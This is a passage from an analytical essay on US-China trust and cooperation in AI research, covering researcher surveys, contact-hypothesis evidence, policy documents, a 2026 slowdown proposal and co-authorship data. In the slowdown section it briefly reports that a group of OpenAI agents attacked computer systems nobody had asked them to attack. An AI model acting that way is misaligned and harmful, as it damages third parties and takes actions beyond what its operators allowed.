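In 2019, AI researchers' distrust of the other side's government was mostly on the Western side. Researchers who had studied in China trusted the US government about as much as those who had studied in the United States did. American-educated researchers had almost no trust in the Chinese government, and European-educated researchers had only slightly more. Trust in companies followed the same pattern. Researchers who had studied in China trusted Google more than American-educated researchers did, while American- and European-educated researchers trusted Tencent far less than Google.

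Zhang and colleagues also asked each respondent working in the United States or China about one of the two militaries. Respondents working in the United States rated the US military at 0.73 and the Chinese military at 0.30. American-educated researchers rated the Chinese military at 0.27, while Chinese-educated researchers rated it at 1.01. The Chinese-educated group rated the US military lower than the American-educated group did (0.56 against 0.92), but with about 16 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

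The figures for China need careful reading. Each one in the table is based on 12 to 19 people, and very few respondents worked in China, so most of those with Chinese degrees had probably moved abroad. People who choose a career in the West are likely to have had a higher opinion of it from the start, and living there may also have changed their views. Researchers who stayed in China might have trusted the US government much less.

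Researchers from all three places trusted scientific organisations and international research bodies most, while the public in Li's surveys trusted their own governments most. The researchers' answers give some support to the idea that scientists from rival countries can work together more easily under a scientific body than under either government, although the organisations that researchers trusted most had little power over AI.

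The same researchers rated managing the risks of US-China competition over AI the least important of 13 issues, giving it 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 2.52. Researchers with first degrees from China gave it 2.26, and those with first degrees from Europe gave it 1.59. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have thought the risk was real but doubted that governments and companies could manage it.

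All of this predates the pandemic closures, the American controls on advanced chips and ChatGPT. There appears to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks AI researchers in both countries how far they trust each other. The recent work covers other questions, and few of its participants are Chinese:

- O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from authors of AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. Of those who named a country, 25% worked in the United States and 8%, or about 300 people, in China. The questionnaire was in English only.
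- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts in AI risk. Only 17 of them gave their region as Asia.
- *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews, including one with a professor from China, and describes its own international comparisons as speculative.

These studies do bear on whether researchers share the fears that are supposed to motivate cooperation. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named a risk to human existence and 4% named alignment and control, while about 11% named malicious use. These figures leave out people's lesser worries, and the answers are from 2024. Still, they suggest that the scientists who sign warnings about losing control of AI may not represent the views of their profession, in the West or in China.

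The professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, either don't believe in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, or think it is years away. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications. If many Chinese researchers think this way, an American who proposes limits to prevent an intelligence explosion might sound insincere to them, and they could easily suspect the kind of trap Sullivan described.

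### The contact hypothesis

Hopes for exchange programmes and dialogues rest largely on an idea that the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. His contact hypothesis holds that people become less prejudiced against another group when they meet its members under the right conditions. There are four:

- the two groups have equal status in the situation;
- they share a goal;
- they have to cooperate to reach it;
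- authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Thomas Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, later described how this might work. People learn that some of their negative beliefs are false. They behave well towards the other group, then adjust their attitudes to match. They make friends, and they begin to question what their own group regards as normal.

Pettigrew and Linda Tropp published the most influential review in 2006. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) reports that the review combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries and found that contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 67th percentile of tolerance. Contact also seemed to improve attitudes towards the other group as a whole, and it reduced prejudice even when Allport's conditions were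 absent, though perhaps by less.

Most of those studies couldn't establish cause, because 71% were surveys and only 5% were experiments (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*). In surveys, people with more friends in another group are usually less prejudiced, but less prejudiced people are also more willing to make such friends. The same problem affects claims about scientists who collaborate across borders.

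Paluck, Green and Green therefore counted only the 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. The average effect was still 0.39, but the smaller and less precise studies reported larger effects, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Only three studies had a pre-analysis plan, a public commitment to a method of analysis before the experiment begins, and the average effect in those three was 0.016. Contact also reduced racial and ethnic prejudice less than other kinds, and no study covered interracial contact among people over 25, the age group of almost everyone who takes part in a dialogue on AI policy.

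Lowe reviewed 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. He also describes a 2024 review by Clochard, which falls between the other reviews in both rigour and results.

| Review | Studies | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, mostly not experiments | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomised experiments | 0.39 |
| Clochard | 44 papers | 0.22 |
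| Clochard, registered in advance only | 13 | 0.13 |
| Lowe, contact combined with something else, such as training | Registered in advance only | 0.13 |
| Lowe, contact alone | Registered in advance only | 0.08 |

Stricter methods give smaller estimates. An effect of 0.08 is about the same as raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Face-to-face programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than others, although experiments that varied one condition at a time usually found that the condition helped.

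A defender of exchanges could reply that most of these programmes were very short. The median programme involved one hour of contact, and in half of the programmes participants met only one member of the other group. A doctoral student spends years in a foreign laboratory, and some members of the Brookings and CISS dialogue may have known each other since 2019. The experiments also studied divisions such as ethnicity, religion, party and immigration. Lowe, who acknowledges that his conclusions are narrow, lists no category for citizens of rival states. Nobody has randomly assigned AI researchers to collaborate with foreigners, so the effect of long professional contact between them could be larger or smaller than any of these estimates.

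Lowe found that contact improved behaviour and attitudes more towards the people participants had met than towards the group as a whole, and this is harder to set aside. An American scientist may come to trust a co-author at Tsinghua completely without thinking any better of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Personal trust is enough for some purposes, such as two engineers warning each other about a fault in a model, if their employers and governments allow it. But a treaty needs trust or verification that extends to people the engineers will never meet.

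Meeting online might work when borders are closed. Seven of the experiments in Lowe's review took place online, and their effects were larger by 0.25 standard deviations on average. In *Virtual contact improves intergroup relations between non-Muslim American and Muslim students*, Hebel-Sela, Hameiri and colleagues studied online meetings between American students and students in the Middle East, North Africa and Southeast Asia. Compared with a control group, participants had better attitudes to the other group and dehumanised its members less. But students getting to know each other have little to hide, while officials and company researchers have to assume that someone may be recording a video call, and will probably say less on one than they would over dinner.

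### Students abroad

Students who live in the other country for months or years have far more contact than the participants in most experiments. But they choose to go, and usually choose where, so they may already differ from students who stay home. Jones partly addressed this problem in *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* by comparing 571 American students, some who had returned from study abroad and others who had signed up but not yet left. Both groups had chosen to study abroad, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the time spent there.

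Students who had studied abroad felt no stronger sense of international community than students who were waiting to go, according to Times Higher Education's *Can study abroad lead to an 'enlightened form of nationalism'?* Those who had been abroad thought they shared significantly fewer values with the people of their host country. They were also more nationalistic, but saw other countries as less of a threat.

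The last result matters most for trust between rivals, because trusting a rival doesn't require liking it or sharing its values. Someone who comes home thinking that the Chinese are very different, but less dangerous than expected, has become more willing to cooperate in the sense relevant here. Jones's design can't measure the effect on people who would never have signed up, who include many of the most suspicious.

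An experiment with several hundred Chinese first-year undergraduates in the United States shows how contact can backfire (Fan, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule*). The students were already more favourable to liberal democracy than their peers in China, perhaps because of their time in America or because families with such views are more likely to send their children there.

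Exposure to xenophobic anti-Chinese comments made students less likely to think political reform was desirable for China and more supportive of authoritarian rule. The effect was strongest among students more likely to reject Chinese nationalism, the group that an exchange programme might most easily win over. Non-racist criticism of the Chinese government had no such effect. The comments did not lower the students' opinion of the American political system, and anger seems to have been the main reason for the change in their views, according to the politics site Good Authority.

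The difference between racist and other criticism is useful to people who run dialogues, because Western participants sometimes worry that raising human rights or censorship will destroy trust. In this experiment, at least, contempt for Chinese people made them more supportive of their government, but frank criticism of the government did not.

The results may not apply to everyone. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when emotions were strong, and graduate students might react differently, as NextShark's *Racism Makes Chinese Students in the US More Supportive of China* notes. AI researchers are more often graduate students than first-year undergraduates. Support for authoritarian rule in China also differs from distrust of American scientists. Reading insults from strangers is milder than the federal investigations that frightened many scientists of Chinese descent.

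### From attitudes to decisions

Even a real change in attitude may not change what anyone does. Suppose officials' estimates of the chance that a rival is trustworthy follow a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Suppose also that officials support restraint only if their estimate is above 67%, the threshold from the assurance game. About 13% of them would then support it. If contact raised everyone's estimate by a tenth of a standard deviation, close to Lowe's results, the share would rise to 15%. If it raised estimates by 0.43 standard deviations, Pettigrew and Tropp's figure, the share would rise to 24%. Both results assume that contact affects trust as much as it affects prejudice, and that every official has the contact.

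A gain from 13% to 15% would rarely decide a policy, but it could matter if the few people who change their minds also brief a minister. This is presumably why organisers of Track 2 talks invite former officials rather than a random sample.

Behaviour can also change when attitudes don't. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren ran 16 weeks of computer classes for young Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria, some in mixed classes and some in single-religion classes. Paluck, Green and Green report that prejudice did not change in either type of class. But men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, because the single-religion classes made their members discriminate more than men who took no class. A survey of attitudes would not have detected this difference, or any harm from training people only within their own group.

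## Which suspicions survive a check against the documents

Surveys show how much people distrust a rival, but judging whether that distrust is justified requires comparing their beliefs with the rival's laws, plans and speeches.

In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu argued that much of the mistrust over AI would not survive a check against the documents. The group, from the University of Cambridge, Peking University and BAAI, published in both English and Chinese. Gabbott later retold the argument for general readers in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*.

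### Misunderstanding as a cause of mistrust

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems built in one country affect people in others, so governments need some common rules. Mistrust between the United States and China is one of the biggest obstacles to them.
2. False or outdated beliefs cause more of this mistrust than people usually suppose, and real disagreements cause less.
3. Countries don't need common rules on everything. Two health services can make different trade-offs in medical AI without harming each other, while two armies that automate their responses to attack could start a war by accident.
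4. Where common rules are necessary, countries can agree on a rule and justify it differently.
5. Networks of experts can carry such agreements into the policies of governments and companies.

The idea of agreeing for different reasons comes from law and philosophy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people often agree on a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that Western and Buddhist traditions can arrive at the same human rights from different starting points. Pak-Hang Wong objects that rules everyone can accept for their own reasons may have too little content to require anything of anyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications is harder to overturn.

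Wong's worry has some support. In 2021 China and the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, yet China continued its surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The group's own example, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, has a similar weakness, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

There is better evidence that experts can influence governments and companies, though their successes may not last. Arms control specialists helped Washington and Moscow reach a shared understanding of nuclear risk during the Cold War. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage, and the company did not renew its contract. But in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

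The claim about misunderstanding matters most for trust. The group supports it mainly with examples, and also with the views of British, Chinese and Japanese participants at a workshop in July 2019. The group accepts that deep disagreements will remain about the state's power over individuals and the links between civilian and military institutions. Nobody has measured how much of the mistrust comes from error and how much from conflict, but we can check how well the group's examples have held up.

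### The examples six years later

**Social credit.** Western newspapers and politicians often described China's social credit system as a single score that the government gives each citizen. The 2020 paper cites Chinese and Western scholars who instead found a patchwork of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud and at corruption in local government. That correction still holds. In March 2025 the Party and the State Council issued 23 measures for the system, which cover government bodies and companies as well as individuals and do not create a national score for citizens. Some of the coercion is real, since Chinese courts blacklist people who defy their judgments and bar them from flights and high-speed trains.

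Many Westerners wrongly assumed that Chinese companies could collect whatever data they liked. The group pointed out that Chinese police had banned 100 apps in 2019 for violating users' privacy. China went much further with its Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, while Gabbott noted in 2023 that the United States had no federal law covering all kinds of personal data. The belief that the Chinese state can see almost anything it wants is much closer to the truth, because the law restrains companies far more than it restrains the police.

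In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, about a tenth of the figures Americans were repeating at the time. Newer figures differ just as widely because they count different things. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, while Bank of America forecast that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach $84–98 billion in 2025, more than half of it from the government. Americans can therefore choose a figure that suits their argument, whether they think China is far behind or want a bigger budget. The claim that the Chinese government spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI was an exaggeration in 2019 but had become plausible by 2025, though the 2025 forecast covers spending on data centres and chips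 rather than research.

Chinese researchers usually read English, while few Western researchers read Chinese. The best-known result concerns China's 2017 AI plan. In an English translation, the plan was for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, said the Chinese government had announced it would dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, replied that China wanted to be *a* global centre, not the only one.

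Chinese has no articles, so the translator had to choose an English one, and Fu's reading is reasonable. But in the same sentence, the State Council set the goal of bringing China's AI theory, technology and applications to a world-leading level. Americans who read the plan as a bid for leadership were therefore right, though Schmidt was wrong about domination.

The group recommended translating important documents, the proposal that others have taken up most fully. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the website China Law Translate and the scholar Jeffrey Ding have translated Chinese AI rules into English, and AI models can now translate a technical standard in minutes. But working out which of a hundred documents a minister cares about still takes someone who knows Chinese politics.

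The other recommendations have had mixed results. The group wanted the main AI conferences to rotate between continents, and one of them, ICLR, met in Rwanda in 2023 and Singapore in 2025. The group also wanted easier visas and exchange programmes for doctoral students and young researchers. In 2020 it knew of only one fellowship devoted to AI ethics and governance, and since then governments on both sides have made travel harder.

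### A line-by-line comparison

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) carried out much of the comparison that the 2020 group had called for, though none of them listed an affiliation with a Chinese institution. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Most dated from 2023 or later and came from national governments or AI companies. The researchers left out international declarations to see what each side tells its own people, which makes the texts better evidence than speeches written to please foreign audiences.

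Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in the original and tagged each relevant passage by the risk or governance method it concerned. This produced 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most of the material agreed, moderate if there was agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged.

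| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; opaque models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
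| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agreed most about ordinary product safety, and less consistently about the dangers that supposedly make cooperation urgent. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard, then removed the reference in a later draft. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classified it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The Americans instead asked how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already do. American documents also discussed AI escaping human control far more often than Chinese ones.

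Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap, which seems to count against the 2020 group's optimism about it. But Siddiqui and colleagues focused on AI documents and did not cover the Personal Information Protection Law, so they may have understated the overlap.

The American half of the comparison is out of date. Nine executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important was Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Official Chinese concern about losing control of AI has become more explicit. On 14 September 2026 a Chinese standards body published a safety framework warning of AI's tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

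The grades are also judgements, and Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often their coders agreed. They also compared white papers from a wide range of Chinese companies with technical reports from only three American ones. The overlap between documents does show that an American who thinks China has no concern for AI safety, or a Chinese official who thinks the same of the United States, is mistaken. It cannot show that either side had misjudged the other, because that depends on what officials believed beforehand.

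### Suspicions that are accurate

The weak overlap on controls over computing power reflects a real conflict. American export controls on advanced chips began under Trump in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, as Siddiqui and colleagues recount. Many Chinese officials believe the controls are meant to keep China behind in AI, and American supporters of the controls openly agree. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American leadership may depend on winning in advanced AI, and that computing power is the only critical resource in which China meaningfully lags. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, likewise argues that a shortage of computing power prevents China's talented laboratories from catching up.

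The controls also create a security dilemma. A Chinese company that loses its supplier has reason to support a domestic chip industry, whatever Washington's motives were. Americans can then take that industry as evidence that China wants independence in order to challenge them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks each country wants to make sure the other cannot gain a chokehold over its technology (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

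Western suspicions about surveillance are also accurate. Anthropic accuses the Communist Party of using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. The company benefits from rules that hold back Chinese competitors, but there is independent evidence. Chinese government papers that journalists obtained in 2019 describe a police data system that listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, which Beijing denies.

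Each side is also right that the other's armed forces use civilian AI. China's State Council called for closer military and civilian integration in the 2017 plan that Schmidt misread. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A researcher in either country may sincerely intend their work for hospitals but have no say in who else uses it.

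### Errors between real rivals

A government can be right about a rival's aims and still be wrong about its laws, budget or unity. Gabbott describes how American executives and lobbyists have opposed privacy rules by arguing that the rules would help Chinese competitors, who supposedly face no regulation. In fact, Chinese companies whose AI services could sway public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration. An American legislator who doesn't know this may reject a safety rule as a burden only on American companies, even when China already has a comparable rule.

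The evidence also counts against the Chinese belief that Washington puts stopping China's technological rise above every other goal. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. A government that put containment above everything else would have refused that money, though the payment means the decision does not prove goodwill.

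More information will not correct every error, because some people benefit from the errors. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies, and that they use the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving too fast. If he is right, company lobbyists would have a reason to ignore China's regulations even if they had accurate translations of all of them.

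### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more detailed proposal on 12 September.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted slower progress, not a halt, and he proposed three steps:

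- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

A global agreement was therefore one part of one executive's plan, though Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported his call to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

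In the same essay, Amodei called for tougher measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the United States to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation and the theft of models. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his view that these steps could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

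American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation only days earlier, which didn't help the essay's reception. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a Cold War playbook. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published his own essay that weekend. He warned that AI from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale and carry out complex attacks, according to KPBS. Chen shared Amodei's fear of what advanced AI could do, but he was worried about American control of it.

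Chinese critics made several separate accusations, and some fit the record better than others.

Chinese critics were right that Amodei wanted to keep China behind, since he had written as much. They also had a point that Americans were writing the rules without China. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared Amodei's plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei did say the plan's steps need not happen in strict order, but he gave China no part in designing the standards that democratic companies would agree on.

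The accusation that safety was only a pretext is weaker. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, and that the company had not slowed its own work. Zhang Xiaorong, a Beijing analyst, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers for others. These are good reasons to suspect mixed motives, but a company can profit from a true warning. China's own standards body warned of recursive self-improvement two days after Amodei did, so the danger he described can hardly be an American invention.

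The least accurate claim, made by Chinese experts in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), was that Americans who wanted a slowdown and Americans who opposed one were pursuing the same policy of containment. Nearly everyone in the American debate wanted to stay ahead of China, but they were deeply divided over whether to slow down. Trump called the push for government action a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A Chinese official who took Amodei's essay for American policy would have misjudged Trump just before negotiating with him.

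The wider American lead that was meant to make a slowdown safe for Americans made it more dangerous for China. Amodei saw that lead as a precondition for slowing down, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. Suppose the wider lead raised America's payoff when China cheats from 0 to 1, and lowered China's payoff when America cheats from 0 to −4. In the assurance game, the trust Washington needs would fall from 67% to 50%, while the trust Beijing needs would rise from 67% to 86%.

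The offer was also no evidence of good intentions, because a hostile United States would be just as willing to propose a slowdown that left it further ahead.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, was more measured. He told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they slowed China down. He recommended starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants, which is close to the easiest agreement on Amodei's own list. His remarks appeared in Chinese, while the Global Times published its accusations in English, so an American who didn't look for a translation would have seen the angrier response first.

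Neither Trump nor Xi seemed interested in a slowdown before their summit on 24 September, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). It is also unclear whether dropping the chip controls would have won China over. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that one concern or another should not hold it back. Gao wants rules that make AI systems trustworthy without slowing research, so he could turn Amodei down even if he trusted him completely.

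## What publications and careers show about joint work

Government documents set out official aims, but Western and Chinese researchers decide for themselves, within the rules, whether to work together. Their papers and job changes record those decisions.

### Counting joint papers

A paper counts as joint work between the United States and China if at least one author lists an American institution as their address and at least one lists a Chinese institution, regardless of nationality. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student in Boston and her former professor in Wuhan therefore counts.

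*AI entanglements*, a report by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, cites a database with 64,325 joint US-China AI publications from 2010 to 2021. That is nearly three times as many as the United States and Britain, the second most prolific pair, produced together.

Such totals are a poor guide to how willing researchers are to collaborate, because both countries publish more every year. Suppose researchers in country A write 100 papers a year with foreign partners, and country B supplies a tenth of the partners available to them. If they chose partners at random, they would write 10 papers with B, but they write 8. Years later, they write 400 papers a year with foreign partners, including 40 with B, which now supplies a fifth of the available partners. Random choice would produce 80. The number of joint papers has risen fivefold, but it has fallen from 80% to 50% of what random choice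 would produce.

### The United States and China against a random benchmark

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, made this comparison for the whole world:

1. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of research.
2. For each year they built a network of countries, in which the strength of a link is the number of papers two countries wrote together. A second network recorded how often researchers in each country cited work from the others.
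3. For each year they also generated 500 random networks. These keep each country's number of partner countries and its total number of joint papers the same on average, but otherwise leave to chance who works with whom.
4. They compared the actual number of joint papers, w, with the average in the random networks, E, and divided the difference by the standard deviation, σ. The result is a z-score: z = (w − E) / σ.

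The benchmark corrects for size. In 2021, French researchers wrote 52 AI papers with colleagues in Tunisia, almost 15% of Tunisia's joint work, and 198 with colleagues in Italy, only about 5% of Italy's.

In this model, σ is about as large as E for two countries as large and well connected as the United States and China, so the z-score is roughly the proportional shortfall. In the invented example, it would fall from about −0.2 to about −0.5.

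The number of US-China papers kept rising, but the expected number rose faster, so the gap between them widened from 2000 to 2021. The gap also widened for citations. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties (a z-score above 2) with 46 countries and China had them with 17, including Pakistan and Vietnam, but the two countries did not have such ties with each other.

Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different kind of random network, made by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their partners. The United States and China still drifted apart, so the finding doesn't depend on a single benchmark.

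The cause of the drift is much less clear. The drift began in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative or the chip controls, so recent hostility between the governments cannot explain all of it. China was also gaining partners elsewhere, especially in developing countries, which reduces the American share of its joint work even if Americans are as welcome as before.

The collaboration data end in 2021, and many papers from that year report work that started in 2020 or earlier. The study therefore misses most of the pandemic closure, Biden's chip controls and the boom that followed ChatGPT.

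### Europe between the two

Gallo and colleagues also followed the 30 countries that publish the most AI research. This table shows the main groups and some of their members.

| Change from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, with no clear trend towards the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |
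| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

Gallo and colleagues hope that the countries that moved closer to both the United States and China can act as bridges, keeping knowledge moving between the two and making it less likely that AI rules will split into rival systems. The finding that some countries moved closer to both is their least secure result. When they used the swapping method, no country did. France, the Netherlands and Israel had moved closer to only one of the two, and Canada, Italy and Japan to neither. The researchers trust their main method more, because nobody knows how many swaps it takes to make a network properly random. Still, the claim that France could be a bridge depends on the method, while the British and German shift towards the United States appeared with both methods.

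That shift and MERICS's findings on Britain can both be right. MERICS found that the share of British AI papers with a Chinese co-author rose from 11% in 2017 to 21% in 2021. But China's joint work with the whole world grew so fast that choosing partners at random would have produced an even larger rise. British universities came to depend more on Chinese partners, though papers with British co-authors made up only about 3% of China's English-language AI research.

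MERICS counted 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both China and Europe, which here means the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. About 47% of them had an author in Britain and about 12% had one in Germany. Between 2017 and 2021, joint papers rose from about 5% to 10% of Europe's AI research, and from 6% to 8% of China's. The Chinese figures would be much lower if they included papers in Chinese, since roughly 80% of the 2020 papers by authors in China appeared only in Chinese-language journals.

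Much of this work depends on a few institutions and on Chinese money. The Technical University of Munich took part in 1,348 joint papers, while 370 of the 527 German institutions with any Chinese co-authors had fewer than ten. About half of the papers named a funder, and 80% of those had Chinese funding. A European government that cut its support for joint research might therefore reduce that research less than it expected.

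MERICS also found that 16,386 of the papers, or 44%, had a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties with. Some of the work with such universities was on medicine or the environment, so not all of these papers are military research. But a European scientist who avoided these institutions altogether would give up a large share of the available partners.

### Machine learning and AI safety

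There is less evidence from after 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It measures international work by the share of author pairs that cross a border. A paper by four people in Beijing and one in Chicago has ten pairs, four of which cross a border, so it scores 40%.

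In machine learning (here, papers at the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences), only about 5% of author pairs in 2020–2024 were in different countries, far less than in the other four subfields. The share of papers with authors in more than one country also fell sharply. Work between the United States and China made up about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning, compared with 12.4% across all five subfields. Li and colleagues link the fall to less US-China work and suggest that worsening relations were responsible.

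They call this speculation, and there is good reason for caution. The same politics applied to computer vision, which has obvious uses in surveillance and weapons, yet the share of vision papers with international authors rose to 40% in the same years. Larger teams also lower the pair measure, and teams grew in every subfield. One foreign author gives a score of 67% in a team of three but only 40% in a team of five.

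The machine learning figure may also be partly an error in the data. The share of these papers with an author from industry fell to about 11% in the same period, although companies were investing heavily in machine learning. A database missing many authors' employers would produce both declines. Li and colleagues list no institution for the paper that introduced PyTorch, one of the most widely used tools in the field, which came largely from Facebook.

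Stronger evidence of a slowdown comes from Stanford University's AI Index. The number of joint US-China AI papers grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, but by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth since 2010. Hardly anyone could travel between the two countries that year.

AI safety is a small part of AI research, but it matters most to people who hope scientists can reduce the shared dangers. Bucknall and colleagues counted American AI safety papers with foreign co-authors, using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research on new technologies. China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and still held that place in 2022, the last year with complete data.

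This shows that safety research was not closed to Chinese scientists as relations worsened. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues also did not compare the counts with a random benchmark, so China's rise to first place may also reflect the size of its research community.

### Where AI researchers study and work

Moving to another country usually involves far more contact than writing a paper with someone there. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang's sample contained 10,280 of those authors, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Stan explains in *China overtakes the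 US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) that the data came from career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results.

Ma and Yang treat the country of someone's first degree as their country of origin. They compare their results with those of a 2022 study by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed.

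| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in China | 27% | 41% |
| Worked in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Worked in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |
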